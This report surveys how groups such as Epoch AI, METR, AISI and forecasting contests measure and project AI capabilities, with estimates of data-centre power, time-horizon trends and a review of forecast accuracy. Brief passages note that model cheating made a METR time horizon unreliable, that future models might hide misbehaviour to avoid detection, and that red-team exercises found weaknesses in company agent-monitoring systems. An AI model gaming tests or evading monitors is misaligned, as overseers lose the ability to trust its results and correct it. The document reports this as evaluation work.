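Epoch AI can learn about data centres without the owners' help, because the buildings are too large to hide. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how staff found an Amazon site in Mississippi. After reading in the *New York Times* that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, they searched satellite images of the county and saw a large area of newly cleared land. The buildings there matched those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

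An AI data centre can look like a warehouse, so staff check for cooling equipment on the roof or around the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are sharp enough to show when builders clear the land and put on roofs. To count the fans on the cooling units, staff buy images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less.

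The fans matter because almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how their capacity depends on features such as the number and diameter of the fans. It then estimates the power of the computing (IT) equipment, and of the whole site:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

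total power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of the site's total power capacity to the power capacity of its IT equipment. Epoch AI normally assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for very large companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for other owners.

Staff counted seven cooling towers at a Google building in Omaha, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

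Permits also cover equipment that builders have not installed yet. Owners usually need an air quality permit that lists their backup diesel generators, whose combined capacity is often close to the site's peak power. This clue is becoming less reliable because the largest AI data centres increasingly have far less backup power than they use. Plans also change, as when builders paused the second phase of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025.

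Epoch AI's staff compare as many sources as they can. For the total power of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, figures from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Staff can then estimate the number of chips from the power. If the building's peak PUE is 1.4, its IT equipment uses 105 MW. If each chip needs 1,200 watts, and servers and other equipment multiply that by 1.74, the building holds about 50,000 chips. With a PUE of 1.2, the estimate would be about 59,000. When staff don't know the type of chip, they infer it from what the owner was buying one quarter earlier.

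The cooling model's estimates have fallen between 77% and 118% of reference values from other sources. Epoch AI adjusted the model using some of the same reference data, so this agreement is weaker evidence of its accuracy. A separate analysis suggests that 80% of the model's estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying the cooling equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Fairwater building, far too much for its size, because staff had applied the formula for cooling towers to a different kind of cooler. The model does not work on standard Amazon buildings because they have no obvious fans outside.

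Even so, the method can give useful notice. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, so an analyst who spots the land being cleared may have more than a year before the chips start running. Finding out who will use the chips is harder, because AI companies often rent capacity under secret agreements.

In early December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46% of the world's working AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the sites are in the United States. Many governments elsewhere publish fewer permits, and Chinese substations are often inside plain rectangular buildings. Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad to make the database more balanced, and in November it published a study of Huawei's data centre at Horinger in northern China.

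Epoch AI releases its data for free, including satellite images it commissioned. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the research firm SemiAnalysis has a similar model but sells access to companies. It adds that Epoch AI's public method does not explain in detail how to interpret the images, so the work would be hard for an outsider to repeat.

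### How METR obtains and tests a model

METR needs access to the models it tests, and it can use public ones through the same interface as customers. For an open-weight model, it has to find a host that runs the model correctly and keeps no data, because METR's tasks are private and a leak could put them into training data. Companies also give METR access to some models before release. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know whose model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename.

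Staff first try the model on a small set of practice tasks and choose a scaffold that suits it. They then make about 1,000 runs on a larger set. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks, rather than the day it would take in theory, because software breaks, tasks need repair and people have to review possible cheating.

Access to models before release lets METR do this work early. It added GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to its public tracker on 19 November 2025, the day OpenAI released it. Google had released Gemini 3 Pro a day earlier, but METR added that model 11 weeks later. Early access probably explains much of the difference, although METR also has limited staff and chooses some models for its own research.

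The tracker charts the 50% and 80% time horizons of public models and shows how each model did on tasks of different lengths. Between March 2025 and May 2026, METR added models on 15 dates, about once a month on average but at irregular intervals. As of early September 2026, it had added none since 8 May, and the page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a result. METR tells readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models.

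METR also waits until a model is public before it publishes a time horizon. The tracker therefore gives the public a trend to extrapolate but no warning of a particular model, even though METR's staff may know months ahead that the model has passed some threshold.

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on access granted by OpenAI. The company provided the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's unedited reasoning, a setup guide and answers to a questionnaire about risk (METR, 2026). Cheating had made the time horizon unreliable, so METR relied on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores shared by OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That conclusion may well be right, but part of the evidence for it came from the company under evaluation.

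METR has been seeking deeper access. It worries that future models could appear better behaved because they have learned to avoid detection, and says pre-release tests of a finished model cannot rule this out. In 2026 its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents, and later did the same at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research. Both exercises uncovered new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*. Such access also makes METR a target. Attackers stole one of its keys to public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

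### A yearly index, an expert scale and a quarterly test

The AI Index has appeared since 2017, normally in spring. Its staff run few measurements of their own and draw on many outside sources. The 2025 edition, for example, used Epoch AI's database to count 40 notable models from American organisations in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and 3 from European ones. The index is useful for comparing years or countries across many subjects, but not for learning about a new model.

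Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (June 2026) cited the Index as evidence that Chinese models had quickly caught up. It also reported that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model released a few days earlier, matched Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in agentic ability. The Index could not cover that model until its next edition.

If data collection for an annual report ends three months before publication, the figures are 15 months old when the next edition appears. A capability measure that doubles every six months would have grown almost sixfold in that time.

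The OECD's AI capability indicators serve a different purpose. More than 50 experts, including psychologists as well as computer scientists, helped to develop nine scales:

- language
- social interaction
- problem solving
- creativity
- metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and critical thinking
- knowledge, learning and memory
- vision
- manipulation of objects
- robotic intelligence

Each scale has five levels, and the fifth matches human ability. Experts compare published results with the level descriptions. They placed the best systems of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 on every scale.

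A ministry planning schools or job training can use these ratings more easily than a benchmark score, because each level describes in ordinary language what a system can do. The scales also include social and physical skills that METR's tasks leave out. But five levels are too few for early warning. A system could improve for years within level 3 while its rating stayed the same, and experts may disagree about when it has reached level 4. The OECD called the 2025 edition a beta version and asked researchers for comments.

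Concordia AI runs its own tests on models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Its platform covers four risks: hacking, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control over AI. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which introduced the platform, argues that developers' own assessments lack common standards and independent checks, and that occasional outside tests can't show change over time. Concordia AI addresses both problems by repeating the same tests on Chinese and Western models each quarter.

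The report for the first quarter of 2026 came out on 29 May, about two months after the quarter ended. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reports that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control had stagnated. Concordia AI has also written a risk framework with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which builds its own models. That relationship may help Concordia AI understand Chinese developers, but it is also a reason to read the ratings with some caution.

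### Panels that assess other people's evidence

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the 2023 summit in Britain. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. About 100 experts contribute, and some 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN have nominated advisers. The report reviews published research, explains where specialists disagree and makes no policy recommendations. The first full report came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

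Bengio's team decided that one publication a year could not keep pace with a field where important changes can happen within months or even weeks, so it released two short "Key Updates" in October and November 2025. The first covered capabilities and the risks they create, and the second (*International AI Safety Report*, 2025) covered how companies, researchers and governments were managing those risks.

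Each subject therefore got one update. Readers following capabilities had the January report, the October update and the February report, with gaps of roughly nine and four months instead of a full year. This is an improvement, but nine months is still more than half the useful life of FrontierMath Tier 4. Writing faster also doesn't shorten delays in the research that the panel reviews. If METR needs 11 weeks to measure a model, a panel that relies on METR cannot report the result sooner.

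The UN General Assembly created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. It must produce a yearly summary of existing research that is relevant to policy without prescribing it. Governments discuss the summary at a new Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose first meeting the UN scheduled for Geneva in July 2026. The panel's leaders can update the General Assembly up to twice a year.

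Governments that distrust American or British institutions may accept this panel's findings more easily. But its yearly report is too slow, like the AI Index, and oral updates to diplomats are a poor substitute for current data. Both panels are most useful for settling which evidence is sound. Officials who need early warning will usually do better to follow the trackers directly.

### A few sources behind many charts

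These bodies share much of their data. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* takes its figures directly from METR. METR runs its tests on Inspect, software from the UK AI Security Institute (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). The institute has also funded METR. Epoch AI has worked with METR on a software benchmark and with the AI Index on the cost of developing AI.

Sharing measurements saves effort and makes results easier to compare. But a reader who sees the same trend on METR's site, on Epoch AI's site and in a panel's report may be looking at one set of measurements three times. Errors spread the same way. When METR corrected its statistical mistake in March 2026, a database updated daily could adopt the new values almost at once, but a yearly report that had printed the old values would keep them until its next edition.

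Most of the trackers also have little information on Chinese and unreleased models. METR has measured models from DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen) and Moonshot AI (Kimi), but it added none from China between late November 2025 and May 2026. Concordia AI partly fills this gap for released models. No public series regularly covers unreleased US or Chinese models.

### Money, access and independence

Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of at least $70,000. The donations with stated amounts total about $50 million since 2022, and about 95% of that came from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Its largest grant was $22.7 million in October 2026. So Epoch AI depends much more on one foundation than on AI companies, although OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic have all been clients or partners.

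Epoch AI's work for OpenAI has caused the most trouble. OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems, but Epoch AI did not disclose the funding until December 2024, when OpenAI announced a high score on the benchmark. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about the funding. Epoch AI later admitted that it should have been more open.

Epoch AI now promises to disclose research sponsorship and data agreements with companies. When choosing partners, it considers whether it will keep full editorial control over what it publishes, and it prefers projects with public results. It aims to charge at least what consultants charge, so that donors do not subsidise companies. These rules are good for protecting Epoch AI's editorial independence, but they do less to protect a benchmark if a company that competes on it has seen the questions. Epoch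 AI also holds some shares in chip and AI firms as part of a diversified portfolio, which gives it a small financial interest in an industry whose growth it measures. It argues that any gains would give it more money when its work matters most.

METR has stricter funding rules. It relies on donations, takes no funding from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. It does accept large amounts of free model use. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, says several companies provide this for research even when METR is not evaluating one of their models. She argues that independence shapes both METR's research and its choice of funders.

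With enough donations, METR could pay for its own use of public models, but donors can't buy it access to unreleased ones. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR says both sides understood the review as a check for confidential information, and that METR didn't change its conclusions or tone as a result. It acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on private information, and advises the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

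Companies can influence a study even when they do not ask for changes. METR sent participants in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) a draft a week before publication, for notice rather than approval. It had also offered them a "silent exit", which let a company leave without public notice, and says its need for good working relationships affected this design. The option probably made companies more willing to join. But if a company with bad results had left, the report would have looked more reassuring and readers would not have known why.

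## How well have measured trends predicted later capabilities?

METR, Epoch AI and the other trackers measure models that already exist. To anticipate later models, analysts extend the trend and assume that growth will continue at the same rate. They can test that assumption by projecting an old rate forward and comparing the result with what companies later released. Only a few such tests are possible so far, because most of the useful measurements begin in 2023 or later.

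### A projection for February 2026

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025. On its current task set, METR puts that model's 50% time horizon at 60 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 32 to 106 minutes. METR's estimate in 2025 was that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, since 2019. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 346 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 5 February 2026. At the 2025 rate, one would have expected

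346 / 207 = 1.67 doublings

60 minutes × 2^1.67 ≈ 190 minutes

METR (2026) measured a time horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes, 12 times that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That is 3.58 doublings, or one about every 97 days. The projection was too low by a factor of almost four.

The measured value already includes METR's March 2026 correction. In the same analysis, METR tried other reasonable ways to calculate the horizon. One was to leave out the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the total. This lowered Opus 4.6's result by 40%, mostly because the model had done very well on five public AI research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop just reflects how much a few tasks can affect the result.

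Errors in METR's estimates of task length probably also inflate the horizons of the best models. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, so the tasks that appear longest are likely to include many whose length it has overestimated. METR simulated the effect of adding more error, then worked backwards to estimate the horizon with no error.

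| Calculation for Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11 h 59 min | 97 days |
| Adjusted for errors in task length | 7 h 38 min | 118 days |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 122 days |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors | 5 h 20 min | 143 days |

The doubling times all start from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That starting point is reasonable even with the error adjustment, because the adjustment made little difference to models before Opus 4.5. Even the lowest estimate is well above 190 minutes, so the projection was too low, but how far too low is uncertain.

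The confidence intervals are wide enough to leave doubt about whether progress accelerated. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true horizon was at the top of its interval and Opus 4.6's was at the bottom, the old rate would have been about right. In April, Lee concluded in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact.

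Claude Mythos Preview's result made it much less likely that the old growth rate still held. When METR added the model to its time-horizon chart on 8 May 2026, the low end of its interval was 8.5 hours. Even starting from the highest plausible value for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 106 minutes, the old rate gives only 7.7 hours for that date.

### The choice of start date

The doubling time depends heavily on which models an analyst compares. Opus 4.6's horizon implies a doubling about every 140 days measured from GPT-4 in March 2023, every 97 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and roughly every 60 days from Opus 4.5, released less than three months earlier. The last figure is the least reliable because a modest error in either measurement would change it greatly.

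METR's own figures vary in the same way. In January 2026 it published doubling times of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. An estimate over a long period includes more models, so a single odd result affects it less, but it also covers years in which companies built models very differently. Using a shorter period shows a change sooner, but one model's lucky result can look like a new trend.

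The choice of tasks also affects the measured growth rate. With METR's previous task set, the doubling time for AI time horizons since 2023 was 165 days. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. Part of the apparent acceleration between METR's two publications therefore came from re-estimating the same models on different tasks.

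A forecaster in February 2025 could still have made a more accurate forecast than 190 minutes. A month later, METR noted in its original paper that growth might have sped up in 2024. On the old task set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, which gives a projection of nine hours for Opus 4.6. But METR calculated that doubling time using models from later in 2025, so nobody could have used it at the start of the test.

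There was clearer evidence before Opus 4.6 came out. In a January 2026 note published by METR (2026), one of the paper's main authors wrote that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since publication, whereas the 207-day rate implies 2.5-fold growth. The author also warned that many people overstate how precise the measurements are. According to Cotra, the long-run rate, starting from Opus 4.5, still implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. METR's estimate for Mythos Preview reached "at least 16 hours" in May.

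### AISI's hacking trend and the models that exceeded it

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) applied METR's method to hacking tasks, and newer models overtook its estimates too, in much less time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. Its Trends Report called this "an estimated upper bound", so AISI already suspected that the true doubling time was shorter. In February 2026, it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both trends.

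AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, succeeded 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Seven months of growth from there would give

- 29 minutes if the horizon doubled every eight months
- 45 minutes if it doubled every 4.7 months.

Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks, which each take an expert at least eight hours, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of the six on every attempt. AISI can't give a reliable time horizon for either model because its longest task takes 12 hours and it has no harder tasks to show where they fail. Sonnet 4.5 may have been slightly above or below the trend, but that could not explain such a large difference between the predicted and actual results.

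AISI had tested how much its 4.7-month estimate depended on any one model by leaving out each model in turn, which gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This narrow range was good evidence that AISI had described the past correctly, but not that the next model would fit the same trend. A change of start date may also explain some of the revision from eight months to 4.7. The chart in the Trends Report begins in early 2023, while the February estimate begins in late 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer.

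The tests probably understate what the models can do. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to compare old and new models, although it has used up to 100 million in its simulated attacks on company networks. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. AISI also found that a newer version of Mythos Preview could complete both of its simulated attacks, one of which no model had completed before. An analyst who dates each improvement by the release of a new model will miss changes like this.

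Epoch AI also found that Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend, using a different method that combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. The index had risen in a nearly straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. AISI said in May that it was unclear whether the two models' results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

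### Why the Epoch index looks steadier

Epoch AI's general index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, has been much easier to extrapolate. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data to December 2025, estimated that the best score had grown by about 15 points a year since April 2024. A later estimate, with data to September 2026, was 14 points a year since September 2024. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the score rose by about 16 points a year.

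GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. At 15 points a year, the best model should have scored about 166 in early September 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167. This is the most accurate projection of the group, although the rate is based partly on four months of data from after GPT-5's release.

Epoch AI found that the best score on the index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, which implies an earlier rate of roughly 8 points a year. Projecting that earlier rate forward from GPT-5 would have given a score of about 159.

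The index and the time horizon also largely measure the same growth on different scales. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five index points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, fifteen points a year equals three doublings, or one every four months. From METR's data, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for the 80% horizon since late 2024, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included. Some of this agreement is expected, because analysts derived the rule from models that METR had measured. But it suggests that the index did better mainly because its trend was fitted to recent years, whereas the 207-day rate averaged recent growth with the slower growth before 2024.

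Both measures leave out most unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), using the company's own version of the index. Infobae adds that Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7 and that METR's was higher because it included unreleased models.

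In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems), Zvi Mowshowitz says that someone looking only at public models could argue that growth had not changed, apart from a jump at Mythos. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out. METR is more cautious and notes that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later increase. Naam points out that much of Anthropic's improvement came from catching up with its rivals. If the acceleration is real and other companies share it, 15 points a year will soon be too low.

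### What scaling laws predict

Scaling laws allow a more exact kind of prediction. They relate a model's size and training data to its training loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token in a text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this formula to more than 400 models:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

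*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the part of the loss that remains however large the model is, because nobody can predict text perfectly. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Increasing both tenfold takes about 100 times the compute and lowers the predicted loss to 1.81. Researchers at Epoch AI later refitted the data and got different constants, but the loss still fell smoothly.

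OpenAI used this regularity when developing GPT-4. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. But it said some abilities remained hard to predict. On one test of judging whether a past bet had been wise, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

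An official can't tell directly from a drop in loss from 1.94 to 1.81 whether the new model can plan a chemistry experiment. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists skills that larger models had and smaller ones lacked. For example, GPT-3's score on a set of arithmetic problems stayed close to zero until the model had about 13 billion parameters, then rose sharply. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted the rise.

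Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many such jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has ten digits and a model gets no credit unless all ten are right. If the digits are independent, the chance of a correct answer is the accuracy per digit multiplied by itself ten times:

| Accuracy per digit | Chance that all ten are right |
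|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

When a test gives no partial credit, the score can stay near zero and then climb steeply even though the underlying skill improves gradually. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

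The scoring method does not explain every sudden jump in performance. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that performance on some tasks stayed at the level of guessing until the training loss fell below a certain value, even with smoother scores. All-or-nothing scoring is also sometimes the right choice, since a password with one wrong character does not work.

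For early warning, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. If a smoother measure exists, analysts should track it, as AISI does when it counts how many of the 32 steps in a simulated attack a model completes. But scaling laws don't show which skill to measure or what level of partial success comes just before full success, so analysts have to work out both, and they have to build the measure before models acquire the skill.

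### From tests to real work

In 2025 the best-known evidence on real work came from a METR experiment, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. METR had 16 programmers do 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. They used models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a time horizon of an hour on METR's tests. An official who relied on those test results alone would have expected a speed-up. However, the study covers few people, and a model that slows down an expert on a familiar project can still be useful on an unfamiliar one.

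By 2026, companies had begun to publish records of their own work. OpenAI reports how often its agents completed real research tasks without help:

| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates are much lower than the test results would suggest. METR's curve for Opus 4.6 shows an 80% success rate on tasks of about 70 minutes and 50% on 12-hour tasks, which implies roughly 70% on three-hour tasks. The comparison is rough because the models came from different companies. The rates also varied with the type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run the company's models.

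The growth rate carried over better. In October, OpenAI's agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had on two-to-four-hour tasks in March. The length of task they could complete around 23% of the time therefore more than doubled in seven months. This is faster than METR's 2025 rate, but the results do not show whether the length doubled as often as every four months. Staff may also have been giving the agents different kinds of task by October.

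Naam is more pessimistic because he looks at the 80% success level. At that level, he puts the time horizon for real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Projections from benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long. He notes that METR had expected a gap of up to tenfold, because it times people who are new to a project. His benchmark figures are extrapolations from index scores, so some of the remaining gap may come from converting those scores into time horizons.

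METR's tests leave out many of the things that make work hard. Nathan Witkin lists some of these in Transformer, and METR acknowledges them. For example, its tasks involve no other agents and seldom require a model to use a limited resource efficiently. METR's newest judgement tasks partly address these gaps. Newsroom America reports that models are still improving exponentially on some work that can be checked.

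New benchmarks of professional work can't yet show how fast the gap is closing. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested models in eleven areas, such as law, finance and chip design, and the best model scored 12%. A single low score depends on how hard the designers made the tasks. The score will become useful for prediction once several generations of models have taken the same test.

### How much notice the trends gave

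Most of these errors can be expressed as time. At the 207-day rate, a model with Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon would have arrived in March 2027.

| Trend | Event | Error in the projected date |
|---|---|---|
| METR's horizon, doubling every 207 days | 12-hour horizon | 13 months too late |
| METR's horizon, doubling every 109 days | 12-hour horizon | About six weeks too late |
| Epoch AI's hacking index | Mythos Preview's score | About seven months too late |
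| Epoch AI's general index, 15 points a year | Score of 167 | Less than a month too late |
| Benchmark horizon used to predict office work | OpenAI's agents reaching the same horizon in real work | About 20 months too early |

The last row assumes that Naam's 33-fold gap is right and that the horizon for real work doubles every four months. If the horizon grows more slowly, as he found between June and October, the error is larger.

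An office that needed a year to prepare for 12-hour horizons and relied on the 207-day rate would have started in March 2026, a month after Opus 4.6 came out. The 109-day rate would have given it more than ten months to prepare, if the office had known to use it. The trend in the general index predicted GPT-6 Astra's score more than a year ahead, but not which new skills the model would have.

The errors go in opposite directions, so a single projected date is a poor basis for planning. Projections of test scores were too late because growth sped up, so it is sensible to fit them to the most recent two years and prepare for even faster growth. Projections of ordinary work were too early, so employment planners can allow more time. Security officials should be more cautious about assuming they have extra time, because an attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once.

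## How well have experts read the signals?

Trend extrapolation uses only past measurements. Experts can also use new papers, company announcements and rumours, so they ought to forecast better. Since 2021, several organisers have tested this by asking people to forecast benchmark scores and then comparing the forecasts with the actual scores. A few groups have also reviewed old lists of emerging issues and counted how many turned out to matter.

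### The 2021 contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. His research group had created two of them, MATH (competition problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions from school to postgraduate level). The other two tested video recognition and resistance to images altered to fool a model. Forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays for accuracy, competed for $5,000 per benchmark. They gave probabilities for the whole range of possible scores, so Steinhardt could also check how likely they had thought the actual scores were.

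Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022) reports that contest forecasters expected the best score on the MATH benchmark to rise from 6.9% at the start of the contest to 12.7% in June 2022. The actual score was 50.3%. On the MMLU benchmark, they expected 57.1%, and the best model scored about 68%. They had considered both results very unlikely. Progress was also somewhat faster than they predicted on video recognition, but somewhat slower on recognising altered images.

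Google published the MATH result, from a model called Minerva, on 30 June, the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had waited a day, the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. A score taken once a year can depend heavily on the timing of a release, even though a day's delay would not have made Minerva less important.

Hypermind's software limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, which may have made them look overconfident. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought there was a 40% chance that, without this limit, his MMLU range would have included the result. But he was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, about $2,500 for a MATH forecast that had no such limit. The group gave about a one-in-four chance of a score above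 50.3% by 2026.

Researchers had tried only a couple of models on MATH, so there was hardly any trend to extrapolate. One reader suggested looking at what had happened to other benchmarks soon after their release. On LAMBADA, a language test, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Knowing of a few such cases would have been a good reason to give a score of 50% on MATH more than a tiny probability.

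### The second round

Forecasts for June 2023 were better. The best MATH score was 69.6%, slightly below the middle of Steinhardt's forecast, and the MMLU result was somewhat above the middle of his range. Steinhardt judges in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) that the Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. The Hypermind forecasters did well on MATH but badly underestimated MMLU again, although they had an extra month of information. Steinhardt had publicly warned them that their median of 72.5% seemed too low, because combining two existing models would already give about 74.2%.

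He also examined why his forecasts had worked. He had listed possible sources of improvement, such as larger models and better ways of prompting them to reason, and estimated how much each might add. Most of these improvements happened. He had forgotten that larger models would usually train on more data too, but he had considered enough other sources that his total was about right.

Some people had inside information that they could not use in their forecasts. One participant wrote that they had skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score many months before the public. Contests that exclude such people, or whose participants keep confidentiality agreements, measure how well outsiders can forecast and may greatly understate how much warning existed inside the companies.

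### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to improve predictions, ran a much larger exercise called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were "superforecasters", who had outstanding records in earlier tournaments on world politics, and specialists in subjects such as AI and nuclear weapons. Over four stages, they had incentives to be accurate and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts. FRI took final answers on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

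By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to four AI results:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
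| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better on every row, but they may have heard about Minerva sooner. In the first stage, the superforecasters put their 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH score at 55%, barely above what Minerva achieved around the time they answered. They raised their forecasts later in the tournament, after some participants read about Steinhardt's contest. Their first answers suggest they were slow to notice an important paper, which is a failure of scanning as much as of judgement.

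### A survey that was nearly right

AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people to predict what would happen by the end of 2025. Its 421 respondents came mostly through its newsletter and social media. Half expected machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they were far from a typical group of experts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

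| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

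On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the forecasts were off by an average of 10 points, whereas a forecast of no change would have been off by 40.

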